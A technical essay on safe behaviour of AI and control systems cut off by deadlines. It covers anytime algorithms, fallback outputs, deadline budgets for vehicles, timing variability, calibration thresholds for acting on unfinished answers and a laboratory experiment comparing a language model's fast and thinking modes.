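# Safe behaviour of AI systems that are cut off by a deadline

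## Deadlines, unfinished computation and the possible answers

An AI system that controls a machine, or advises a person who is about to act, may have to answer before it has finished computing. A car needs a path before it reaches an obstacle, a triage nurse needs a priority while the patient is still waiting, and a security team needs a response while the intruder is still in the network. Two fields have worked on this problem. Engineers of real-time systems, such as the computers in aircraft and railways, mostly try to make sure that a computation finishes on time. Researchers on anytime algorithms, a field that began within artificial intelligence in the late 1980s, try to get something useful out of an unfinished computation.

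Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 2 metres per second when a pallet falls across its path, 3 metres ahead. The robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. It will cover the other 2 metres in one second, which is how long its planner has to find a way round. When that second is nearly over, the planner has a handful of candidate routes and has checked the best one only halfway along. It could send that route to the wheels, repeat its last command (the worst choice here, since that was to drive straight on), brake, call an operator, or report that it has no plan yet.

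### Deadlines and cut-offs

The deadline is the latest moment at which an answer is still usable. The robot's deadline comes one second after the pallet falls. Puschner (2024) notes in *Introduction to Real-Time Systems*, a set of lecture slides from TU Wien, that the environment determines deadlines. A faster processor would not change the robot's deadline, but driving more slowly would. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs only a quarter of a metre to stop and has 2.75 seconds to plan.

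The cut-off is the moment at which the computation stops, and it has to come before the deadline. If the deadline is one second and the command takes 100 milliseconds to reach the brakes, the planner must stop at 900 milliseconds. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, show how easy it is to get this wrong in software. In their first code sample, a task checks the clock only after completing its work, so it detects an overrun when it is already late and may have delayed other tasks. As an alternative, they describe an execution budget, where the operating system raises a signal when the task has used up its allotted time, whether or not it has finished. Designers of safety-critical systems use such budgets widely.

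How much a miss matters depends on the deadline. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, sorts deadlines by the consequence of lateness:

- A deadline is hard if a late result may have catastrophic consequences for the system under control. The robot's deadline is hard.
- It is firm if a late result is useless but does no damage, as with a video frame that arrives after its turn.
- It is soft if a late result still has some use, as with a message on an operator's screen.

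Most real products contain hard, firm and soft tasks, and Buttazzo recommends treating each type differently. Engineers should guarantee before the system runs that hard tasks will meet their deadlines. The system should check firm tasks at run time and drop those that will miss their deadlines. For soft tasks, a good average response time is enough.

A task's average running time is almost irrelevant when it has a hard deadline. Buttazzo illustrates this with a story about a man who drowned in a stream with an average depth of six inches. According to Lipari and Palopoli, a task's worst-case execution time can be orders of magnitude above its average but occur very rarely. Reserving enough time for the worst case therefore leaves the processor idle almost all the time, but if designers reserve less, some computations will not finish. Much of modern AI runs with less time reserved than the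 worst case needs, so it matters what an unfinished computation returns.

A deadline is also a simplified way to describe how an outcome's value depends on time. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, prefers a utility function, which gives the value of an outcome and can decline gradually with time. In such a function, the value declines gradually for a soft deadline, drops to zero for a firm one, and drops far below zero for a hard one, because a late answer then does harm.

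### Algorithms that survive an interruption

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988, in work on planning under time pressure. Such an algorithm returns a valid answer whenever it stops, and tends to return a better one the longer it runs. For example, Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 can start from a guess of 1 and then produce 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. The error falls from 0.41 to 0.09, then to 0.002, then to about two millionths, so the answer is already usable after the second step.

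*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) lists the properties that make an anytime algorithm useful. Interruptibility means the algorithm gives some answer whenever it stops. Monotonicity means the quality of the answer does not fall over time. Consistency means quality correlates with computation time, so 400 milliseconds gives roughly the same quality from one run to the next. Diminishing returns means the large improvements come early.

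Newton's method has all four properties, at least when it starts from a sensible guess. Many search methods are not monotonic on their own, because each new candidate may be worse than the last. The usual fix is to store the best candidate found so far and return it, but this works only if the program can score candidates while it runs. Zilberstein calls this property recognisable quality. A route planner has it because it can measure a route's length and its clearance from the shelves, but a program that labels photographs would need to know the right label to score its own. Whether an AI system can safely return its best answer so far therefore depends largely on whether it can score its answers.

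Zilberstein lists three kinds of quality: certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how much detail it contains). They affect safety differently. An early answer that lacks specificity is true but vague, such as "there is something in the aisle". One that lacks accuracy is off by an amount that the designer can often bound. One that lacks certainty may be wrong, and the robot would still have to act on it.

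A performance profile records the quality of the answer as a function of running time. Zilberstein works with profiles of the form

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ sets how fast the algorithm improves. Let the robot's planner have λ = 5 per second, and let 1 stand for the best possible route. Quality is then 0.39 after 100 milliseconds, 0.63 after 200, 0.86 after 400, 0.95 after 600 and 0.99 at the cut-off of 900. Stopping the planner at 600 would cost almost nothing, and stopping it at 100 would cost a lot.

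These figures are averages over many situations, so an average of 0.86 could mean that nine situations in ten score 0.96 and the tenth scores zero. With a hard deadline, the situations that score zero are the main concern. Zilberstein therefore also uses profiles that give the whole probability distribution of quality at each moment. Conditional monotonicity requires that answers not get worse over time on any single input, which is stricter than requiring the average to rise.

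Profiles also help a designer to divide time between two stages, say perception and planning. Zilberstein takes two algorithms with profiles of the form above, assumes that the quality of the whole is the sum of the two qualities, and shows that the best split is the one at which an extra millisecond is worth equally much in either stage. With t seconds in total, the first stage should get

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

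With λ₁ = 5, λ₂ = 10 and 0.9 seconds, the slower first stage gets about 0.55 seconds and the second about 0.35. The sum is a convenient assumption but a doubtful one for a safety system, because an excellent plan for avoiding a pallet is useless if the perception stage has located the pallet in the wrong place.

The algorithms discussed so far are interruptible. A contract algorithm also trades time for quality, but its running time must be fixed before it starts. A planner of this type might lay a fine grid over the floor if given 900 milliseconds, and a coarse one if given 200. If it is stopped 600 milliseconds into a 900-millisecond run, it may have nothing useful to return. Contract algorithms are easier to build, and Zilberstein and Stuart Russell found a way to turn any of them into an interruptible one. The program runs the algorithm with a contract of 1 unit of time, then 2, 4, 8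 and so on, and keeps the last completed answer. If it is interrupted just before the 8-unit run finishes, at almost 15 units, the stored answer comes from the 4-unit run, which took a little over a quarter of the elapsed time. That share never falls below a quarter.

Zilberstein calls this penalty small and constant. It is constant, but how small it is depends on where the cut-off falls on the profile. If the robot's profile also describes its contract planner, the planner reaches a quality of 0.68 in a quarter of 900 milliseconds, compared with 0.99 in the full 900. A designer who knows the cut-off in advance therefore does better with a contract algorithm, while one who doesn't has to accept the penalty so that the system can be interrupted.

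### Why neural networks do not fit easily

An ordinary neural network is not an anytime algorithm. It passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and only the last layer produces scores for the possible answers. If a network with 50 layers stops after the thirtieth, it leaves a few thousand numbers that no other component can use as a label or a steering angle. Its performance profile therefore stays at zero until the final layer has run, then jumps to its maximum. It is also a poor contract algorithm, because one network has roughly one running time. A designer who wants a quicker answer must load a smaller network or add early exits, which are extra outputs partway through the layers. Early exits make the network interruptible, but they do not by themselves guarantee that a later exit gives a better answer than an earlier one.

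A language model that reasons in text before it answers looks more promising, because software can stop it at any word and still have some text to return. But partway through, that text may contain no conclusion, or one that the model would have rejected later, and nothing in the text reliably distinguishes unfinished reasoning from finished reasoning. The software can instead require a final answer immediately. The output then has the form of an answer, but its quality still has to be measured.

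### Five things a stopped system can return

The robot's options at the start were examples of five general ones. The most attractive is to return the best answer so far, provided that it is valid as it stands. The first half of a route, for example, does not reach the destination. Early answers that are complete but coarse are easier to trust. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of how vision systems cope with unfamiliar images, gives the example of a disaster-response drone that can tell that an area is flooded but not what kind of land lies under the water. A rescue coordinator can use that partial answer. The drone is limited by unfamiliar data rather than by time, but the same answer would be equally useful at a cut-off.

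A system can also return its previous answer. Lipari and Palopoli describe this as the typical strategy in both control and multimedia software: the new command never arrives, the buffer still holds the old one, and the motors use that. Once is usually harmless. Repeated often enough it can make the controlled system unstable, and the threshold is open to calculation. Suppose the robot's distance from its intended line halves in every control cycle with a fresh command and grows by half in every cycle with a stale one. If each cycle is late with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared distance changes each cycle by a factor of

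(1 − p) × 0.25 + p × 2.25

which stays below 1 only while p is below 0.375. Lipari and Palopoli give the general condition for systems with many variables, and it has the same structure. Independence is the weak spot here. The cluttered scene that made one cycle slow is usually still there in the next, so late cycles come in runs and the real margin is likely to be thinner. That is a reason to limit runs directly, for instance with the kind of rule the two authors describe: at most two misses in any ten cycles, and never two in a row.

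The third possibility is a cautious default, an output that engineers chose beforehand and that does not depend on the unfinished computation. The robot's default is to brake. The cautious choice depends on the application, even in harmless cases. A video player that repeats the last frame shows a brief freeze, but an audio player that repeats the last sample makes a noise, so Lipari and Palopoli suggest that silence is sometimes better.

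The system can also hand over to a person. Dymond's drone can express its uncertainty and recommend that someone catalogue the area by hand. A handover takes time, though, since the person has to notice the request, understand the situation and act between the cut-off and the deadline. There may be enough time for this with a survey drone, but there isn't with a robot 3 metres from a pallet, so a design can't rely on a human operator to handle a one-second deadline.

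The remaining option is an explicit "not finished", which leaves the decision to whichever component receives it. This has to be a distinct message, since sending nothing is not enough. If a perception module that ran out of time sends an empty list of obstacles, the planner will treat the aisle as clear. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, make the related point that a component's sudden silence also conveys information when other components expect continuous output. It is much better for the designer to decide what that information is.

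A system may combine several of these answers, as when the robot brakes and also alerts an operator. Whatever it returns, its memory must still be in order after the interruption. Lipari and Palopoli warn that an aborted task has to release its locks and leave every data structure consistent, which is not always easy. If the route is left inconsistent, the wheels may receive the first half of a new route joined to the second half of an old one.

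### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

The acceptable answers at a deadline depend on whether the controlled system can reach a safe state. Puschner calls a system fail-safe if its environment offers a safe state that the system can reach after a failure. In train signalling, the standard example, setting the signals to red stops the trains. A fail-operational system has no such state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its flight control computer must keep providing at least minimal service. A cautious default is therefore nearly always available for a fail-safe system, whereas a fail-operational system needs a real answer every time, even if it is a poor one.

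Whether a state is safe depends on the whole application, not just the computer. Switching off the robot's planner does not make the robot safe while it is still rolling. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, it drops to zero torque, which is a safe failure for that motor alone. Whether the steering system has also failed safely depends on how much torque the other motor can supply. Similarly, when an AI component returns "not finished", somebody has to check that another component can take over.

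Usage of the terms varies. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full performance after a fault and call reduced but safe performance "fail-degraded", whereas Puschner also uses "fail-operational" for systems that keep only a minimum level of service. The difference is large enough to matter in a contract between a supplier and a manufacturer. Both sets of terms were made for faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed processor. A planner that runs out of time on a cluttered scene may have no fault and just be processing a difficult input, which will happen far more often than a hardware failure.

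Graceful degradation is the broader idea that a system should lose capability in steps and in a sensible order. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the common form, in which a computer stops its less important programs to keep the critical ones running. It also mentions a variant that lowers the performance of one program and leaves the others alone. An early answer from an anytime algorithm resembles this variant. The steps can be specified in advance. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) arranges specifications in a lattice, an ordered structure in which a stronger set of constraints goes with a stricter specification. When a constraint such as "the planner has finished" no longer holds, the system falls back to a weaker specification in the lattice.

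*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, accepts reduced operation only where the remaining protection has proved adequate, and advises against adding degraded modes for their own sake. By the same test, a rule that lets the robot follow a half-checked route at walking pace is better than braking only if someone has shown that, at that speed, the robot can still stop before reaching anything the planner had not yet checked.

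## Working out the deadline and the model's share of it

The deadline comes from the process under control, so a designer can work it out before choosing a model. For a vehicle, the calculation starts from the stopping distance. A car that travels at speed v and takes t seconds to respond covers v·t metres before it begins to slow down, and another v²/(2a) metres while it brakes at deceleration a:

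stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

If the car has d metres in which to stop, the longest response time it can afford is

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

Triage and incident response have no formula this simple, but the steps are the same. The designer finds when treatment or containment would come too late, then subtracts the time needed for everything that has to happen between the model's answer and that moment.

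### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 18 metres per second, about 40 mph, when a crate on the road comes into view 47 metres ahead. The car should stop 2 metres short of it, so d is 45. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 27 metres. That leaves 18 metres, which the car covers in one second, so the brakes must be fully on within one second of the crate coming into view.

The model gets a good deal less than that second. With invented but plausible figures, the budget looks like this:

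| Where the time goes | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Age of the camera image when computation starts | 60 |
| Noticing that the model has overrun | 10 |
| Switching to the fallback | 30 |
| Building up full brake pressure | 150 |
| Margin | 50 |
| Left for the model | 700 |

In general,

model's share = (d − v²/(2a)) / v − (sensing + detection + switching + actuation + margin)

The switching time is small only if the fallback is already in memory. Kalra (2024), in *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that loading a neural network can take up to 14 times as long as running it, so loading a smaller network at the cut-off may save no time. Other systems need extra lines in the table because a model on a shared server may wait behind other users' requests, and a language model may keep writing after the order to stop.

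The result is very sensitive to speed. At 20 metres per second, the same car needs 33 metres to brake, and the model's share drops from 700 milliseconds to 283. Deceleration matters as much, and a has to be the deceleration the fallback will achieve. On a wet road, or with a fallback that brakes gently at 4 metres per second squared, the deadline shrinks to a quarter of a second. The other items in the table take longer than that, so no model is fast enough and the car has to drive more slowly.

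A car can also track its deadline while it drives. *Dual Stress* (2026) divides the deceleration the car needs by the most it can achieve. For the crate, this ratio starts at 0.6 and reaches 1 after one second, when braking alone can only just avoid contact. In the study, an alarm counts as useful only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before that point. In some collisions the ratio is above 1 from the start, so there is no deadline to meet.

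If the obstacle is moving, d changes during the response. The safety rules in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) add the distance that a vehicle ahead will travel while braking to the car's available gap, but add nothing for an approaching vehicle. They then solve for the highest speed at which the car could still stop within the available gap.

### Sight distance and steering

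The distance d in the formula is the distance at which the system detects the obstacle, so it varies with the model. Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) showed this in *D3* with a real car, a replica pedestrian and two object detectors. The fast detector recognised the pedestrian at 40 metres and the slower, more accurate one at 72. At 17 metres per second, the car needed 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, so it would have hit the pedestrian. The slower detector was safer because it recognised the pedestrian 32 metres farther away, while even an extra half-second of response time would add only 8.5 metres to the stopping distance. A designer therefore has to calculate the deadline separately for each candidate model.

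Deadlines can also come from sources other than stopping distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, added artificial delay to a driving network in simulation. The car completed at least 91% of its routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most 8% with a delay of 200 milliseconds, when it collided in 83% to 100% of runs. At 18 metres per second, an extra 100 milliseconds adds only 1.8 metres to the stopping distance, which can hardly explain so large a drop, so stale steering commands are the likelier cause.

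How long a car can keep using an old answer depends on what its controller does with it (Huang, Wan and colleagues, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, 2026). If the controller repeats the last command, errors accumulate, and the deadline is one control period. If it follows the last planned path while correcting for the car's current position, the deadline can be longer, but engineers have to test the complete loop to find out how much longer. The 700 milliseconds in the example would suit a planner with a separate controller underneath it but would be far too long for a network that steers the car directly.

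### Worst-case execution time

The traditional way to guarantee that a program finishes within its share of the deadline is to find its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. Finding this bound can be difficult even for a plain neural network, which does the same arithmetic for every input, because that arithmetic can take very different amounts of time on a graphics processor (GPU).

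In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how much a model's running time can vary. They ran five image classifiers 50,000 times each while other programs kept the computer's main processor busy with file and memory operations. One small network had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. The engineers had reserved a processor core for the task, but the main processor still had to call the GPU's driver software to start every run, and nothing guarantees how long those calls take.

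When the team moved the whole loop onto the GPU, so that the main processor started it only once, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell to between 9 and 86 microseconds across the five networks. That removes a large source of delay but does not establish a worst case. If the runs are independent, 50,000 runs without a long stall are still compatible with a rate of about six stalls per 100,000 runs, or two an hour at ten runs per second. Programs that share the GPU also still compete for its memory.

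*DARIS* (2025) reports that running one network at a time on a GPU makes timing more predictable but wastes capacity, while sharing the GPU leads to overly conservative worst-case estimates. *MultiVic* (2025) argues that existing GPUs cannot offer predictable timing and proposes a new processor designed for it.

The software around a network also adds variation in timing. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) found in *ADPerf* that obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware, two widely used driving systems, takes longer when there are more obstacles. The choice of model matters too. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports a long tail of slow runs for the large driving model UniAD and stable timing for the much lighter TCP.

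Even if the bound were correct, reserving 98 milliseconds for the small classifier would leave the processor idle about 99% of the time. Measuring the slowest run and adding a margin can also fail, because the test may not have included the true worst case. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) concludes that absolute timing guarantees are impractical for driving software and that designers must expect occasional misses. Industry often uses a rule of thumb such as a "50% buffer". *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) criticises this practice because nobody knows how far the buffer is from the real safety limit.

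### What a percentile leaves uncovered

The usual alternative is a percentile budget. The designer measures many runs and requires that, say, 95% or 99% of them finish within the model's share. Huang and colleagues use the 95th percentile to decide whether a driving model may run on a given vehicle. They measure the time from the arrival of the newest camera frame to the finished plan, because the network's own running time is only a lower limit on this total, which can rule a model out but cannot show that it is fast enough.

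He and Shi (2025) report in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a full-size car running Autoware took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from perception to decision, with a 95th percentile of 789, a 99th of 1,037 and a maximum of 1,418. The choice of percentile matters because the average is well within the crate example's budget of 700 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile exceeds it. With the same sight distance and brakes, the example car could allow for the 99th percentile by slowing to 16.5 metres per second, and for the maximum by slowing to 15.

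However, each total is exactly the sum of the corresponding figures for four stages: preprocessing, localisation, perception and planning. Adding the stages' 99th percentiles gives the right total if all the stages are slow on the same frames, but probably overestimates it otherwise. Suppose two stages each take 10 milliseconds with probability 0.8 and 15 milliseconds with probability 0.2. Both are slow 4% of the time if they vary independently, but 20% of the time if the same crowded scenes slow them both.

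Toba and Azumi (2024), in *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time*, combine whole distributions in this way instead of adding worst cases:

P(total = y) = Σ P(first = x) · P(second = y − x)

The formula assumes that the stages' running times are independent. This is doubtful in traffic, where more road users mean more work for several stages at once. Engineers can avoid the assumption by timing the whole chain on each frame.

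Even an accurate percentile does not limit how late the remaining answers are. They can also come in a row, which is why Xu and colleagues also set limits on consecutive misses. Nor does the percentile show which situations the late answers occur in. Pham and colleagues found more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 recorded frames. A system could be late on every one of those crowded frames and still meet a 99% target. Designers should therefore measure percentiles separately for crowded scenes and test with inputs chosen to cause overruns.

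The target also determines how often the fallback runs. At ten plans per second, a 99% target permits 360 late plans an hour. If each one triggered emergency braking, the car would be unusable and would endanger the drivers behind it.

### D3: deadlines that change with the scene

Gog and colleagues built D3 (Dynamic Deadline-Driven) around the observation that both the time available and the time the software needs depend on the scene. In data from Baidu's Apollo cars, the 99th percentile of perception time was 3.3 times the mean, largely because the traffic-light detector's running time depended on the choice of camera and the number of lights in view. A schedule that reserved enough time for the 99th percentile would use less than a third of that time on average.

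In D3, separate software called the deadline policy monitors the surroundings, sets a deadline for the whole chain and divides the time among the components. Each component then picks a method that should finish within its share. For example, a detector can switch to a smaller network, and a planner can run an anytime algorithm until its time is up. A component can also run a fast and a slow method side by side and use the slow result only if it arrives in time.

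D3 treats a missed deadline as an exception, which in programming is an event that interrupts normal execution and starts a special routine. That routine immediately sends later components a usable output, such as the previous plan shifted to the car's current position. The late computation can stop, or it can continue in the background so that the next cycle can use its better result. D3 also notifies later components of the miss, and they can start with incomplete input. After several misses, the policy can trigger a simple manoeuvre such as braking or pulling over. The policy has its own deadline, and missing it triggers the same manoeuvre.

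In tests, the special routine started 0.1 milliseconds after a missed deadline. Over 50 kilometres of simulated driving, the researchers' driving software missed 0.6% of its end-to-end deadlines without these routines and none with them. With the routines, some output therefore always arrived on time, though it was not necessarily good.

The main experiment compared four ways of running the same software over a difficult 50-kilometre simulated course:

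| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Components run at fixed intervals based on worst-case times | 78 |
| Components run whenever their input arrives | 36 |
| Best fixed deadline, with routines for misses | 34 |
| Deadline changes with the scene | 25 |

The paper's headline figure, 68% fewer collisions, compares the last row with the first. Most of that gain comes from abandoning the worst-case schedule. Compared with the best fixed deadline, the reduction is 26%, or nine collisions, a difference that chance could produce between counts of this size. However, the researchers let only the detector adapt, so the experiment did not use everything D3 can do.

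Two staged scenes give clearer evidence for changing deadlines, because no fixed deadline was best in both. In the first, a person steps out from behind a truck while the car is driving at 12 metres per second. The configuration with a 200-millisecond deadline detected the person 20 metres away and avoided a collision. Slower configurations hit the person, and the slower the configuration, the higher the speed of impact. The fastest configuration, at 125 milliseconds, also hit the person, because its weak detector found nothing until 12 metres. In the second scene, the car approaches a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle at the back, and the slower, more accurate configurations did better.

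### Driving software in 2025 and 2026

The models have become much slower since D3, whose detectors took between 20 and 262 milliseconds. Many current systems use one large network that turns camera images into a driving plan, sometimes after reasoning in text. Huang and colleagues timed a range of these systems on an idle GPU. The one that did best on a standard driving benchmark scored 91.2 out of 100 and had a median time of 947 milliseconds. An older design scored 88.1 and took 85 milliseconds. In the crate example, the higher-scoring system would produce its plan too late for the car to stop.

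The same team then tried its 95th-percentile test on a full-size vehicle. The test ruled out the two highest-scoring models, and neither completed a trip when the team ran them anyway. The model that the procedure selected passed four of five trips. The sample is tiny, but the results support checking the time budget before comparing scores.

General-purpose models are even further from the necessary speed. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four of them drove a real Toyota Corolla. The car kept moving while they reasoned, as long as a motion command was in force, and the median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. But specialised models are getting faster. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the latency of a 10-billion-parameter driving model from 717 to 151 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy, mostly by reusing work from the previous frame and generating text and paths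 faster.

A faster model may not help much if most of the delay is elsewhere. In He and Shi's car, passing data between programs took 369 of the 522 milliseconds. They estimate that keeping the data in shared memory would reduce the average to 290 milliseconds, though this is partly a projection because they made the change in only one of the four stages. Better scheduling also helps. In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025), it kept the worst observed time on a simulated Autoware benchmark under 25 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. That benchmark covers a shorter chain than He and Shi measured, so its results are weak evidence of how a whole car would perform.

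D3 adapted the deadline to the road. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, adapt the model to the state of the computer. Before each run, their software chooses among several settings of one driving model, which differ in how much of the image the model processes. It allows a setting only if

L₀ · (μ + κσ) ≤ time limit

where L₀ is the setting's normal running time, μ is how much slower than normal recent runs have been, σ is how much that slowdown has varied, and κ is a safety factor. With a limit of 130 milliseconds, a recent slowdown of 1.2, a variation of 0.1 and a κ of 2, the software can choose any setting that normally takes up to 93 milliseconds. A standard inequality would require a κ of about 4.4 to keep misses below 5% whatever the distribution, and the allowance would then fall to 79. Pei and colleagues instead tune κ on recorded runs, which permits larger settings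 but gives up the guarantee.

At the 130-millisecond limit, their method raised the driving score from 63.0 to 76.7, with late answers counted as zero. Counting them as zero suits a firm deadline but is too lenient for a hard one. The method also has no fallback of its own. If no setting fits the limit, it runs the fastest one, which may still be late.

Toba and Azumi's method tries to predict missed deadlines. At the start of each stage, it checks how likely the remaining stages are to finish on time, and orders an emergency manoeuvre if the risk of a miss exceeds a chosen threshold. Earlier versions assumed that every remaining stage would take its worst-case time, so they often stopped cars that would have met the deadline. Waiting longer reduces these false alarms but leaves less time to brake. Yano and Azumi list the best moment to switch as an open problem. They also list the problem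 of guaranteeing processor time for the emergency manoeuvre, which is itself software and has to run when the computer is overloaded.

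## Choosing what to return and writing it as a requirement

At the cut-off, the system has an unfinished answer and a fallback, and it can use only one of them. It should use the unfinished answer only if it has a higher expected value than the fallback.

### The threshold for using an unfinished answer

Suppose an automated laboratory has to accept or reject a sample before the next process step begins. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one costs 9, and rejecting earns nothing. If the sample is good with probability p, accepting it is worth, on average,

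p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. At 95%, accepting gains half a point. At 85% it loses half a point, even though the sample is still far more likely to be good than bad.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same scoring for tests of language models. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A t of 0.9 gives the penalty of 9. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined instead give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This puts the threshold at zero, so a model tuned to such tests does best by always guessing. Guessing is undesirable when a deadline cuts the model off.

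The laboratory's fallback was worth exactly zero, which is unusual. If a correct answer earns g, a wrong one costs c and the fallback is worth f, the system should use the answer when

p > (c + f) / (g + c)

Fallbacks can also do harm. Rejecting a good sample wastes material, braking hard endangers the cars behind, and disconnecting a server cuts off everyone who uses it. If the laboratory's fallback is worth −3, its threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Doing nothing also needs a value in the formula, because a patient without a priority keeps waiting and a robot without a command keeps rolling. If the fallback is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always use its best guess. This is nearly the case for an aircraft with no safe state.

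C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining to answer, a classifier should answer only when its most likely label has a probability above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary with the input, which suits a fallback such as braking, since braking is much riskier with a lorry close behind than on an empty road. The confidence estimate has to be accurate mainly around the threshold. If c is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

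### Confidence at the moment of stopping

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If an overconfident system reported 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, the laboratory would accept them all and lose an average of one point per answer. An underconfident system would use the fallback too often, which is usually the less harmful mistake.

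Good calibration on finished answers does not carry over to unfinished ones. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five language models as research agents that searched the web for up to 80 steps and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with a correct answer. At the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still too high.

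Rescaling the confidence levels would correct their average but not their ranking. Given one successful and one failed run, confidence at the halfway point was higher for the successful run at most 60% of the time, compared with 85% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning the line of search they were following when they gave their halfway confidence. On coding tasks, where early actions constrain later ones, the halfway figure was higher, at 66% to 78%. These results concern the outcome of the completed run. An answer extracted halfway is probably right less often, so overconfidence at a real cut-off may be worse.

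Designers therefore need to measure calibration separately at each likely cut-off. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, define a suitable measure, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at each thinking budget. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its general success rate on a question before it reasons, and its confidence in the answer it has produced afterwards. A model interrupted while reasoning is between these two points and may need a third estimate. Prediction sets can provide a statistical guarantee for some early answers, as the section on perception models explains.

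A designer can also build the threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained to read a target accuracy in the prompt and answer only if they expect to meet it. With a target of 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model answered about half of the questions and got roughly 81% of those right, averaged over eight benchmarks. Under the laboratory's scoring, an answer that is right 81% of the time is worth −0.9 on average, so rejecting every sample would have been better. The model met its targets on school mathematics but fell far short on obscure facts, so a designer has to check the threshold on the inputs the system will receive.

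### Delivered value

Even a well-chosen answer is worth nothing if it arrives late. Delivered value is the average value of the actions the system carries out, counting the fallback wherever an answer was late or invalid. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer gives the wrong delivered value when the most valuable answers take longest.

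They score each answer by its gain over the fallback, so an answer that agrees with the fallback gains nothing, however fast it is. In their example, the average gain is 0.2 and half the answers arrive on time, so the shortcut of multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the on-time answers are the easy ones and gain 0.05 each, while the late ones would have gained 0.35, the system delivers 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of that estimate.

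In general, if π is the share of answers that are valid and t is the share of valid answers that arrive on time,

predicted − delivered = π × t × (1 − t) × (average late gain − average on-time gain)

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. It disappears if all the answers are on time or all are late. If late answers are worth less than on-time ones, the shortcut's prediction is too low. Separate figures for accuracy and speed cannot reveal the error, because they do not show which answers were late.

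### The laboratory experiment

Barazandeh and colleagues tested this on simulated decisions in a laboratory that makes optical fibre or quantum dots, which are semiconductor nanoparticles. After one, three or five noisy measurements, a language model accepts or rejects a sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny penalty for removing the sample. The threshold for accepting is therefore a 50% probability that the sample is good. The hidden process has only 42 possible states, so the researchers could calculate this probability exactly for each sample. If the answer is late or malformed, the laboratory rejects the sample.

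They compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. Fast mode answers directly, while thinking mode can write a reasoning trace first. Without a deadline, thinking mode performed much better. In a version of the task that also offered further measurement or tuning, it reduced the average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057. Much of that gain came from recognising that there was no time left to continue. Higher effort settings took longer and brought no detectable improvement.

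When the model could only accept or reject and had 60 seconds to do so, thinking mode earned 0.123 points more per decision than fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, about the model's median response time, the advantage was 0.005 points. In one case, fast mode rejected a sample that was 99.98% likely to be good given the measurements. Thinking mode accepted it but took 3.7 seconds, so under the shorter deadline the laboratory discarded a good sample.

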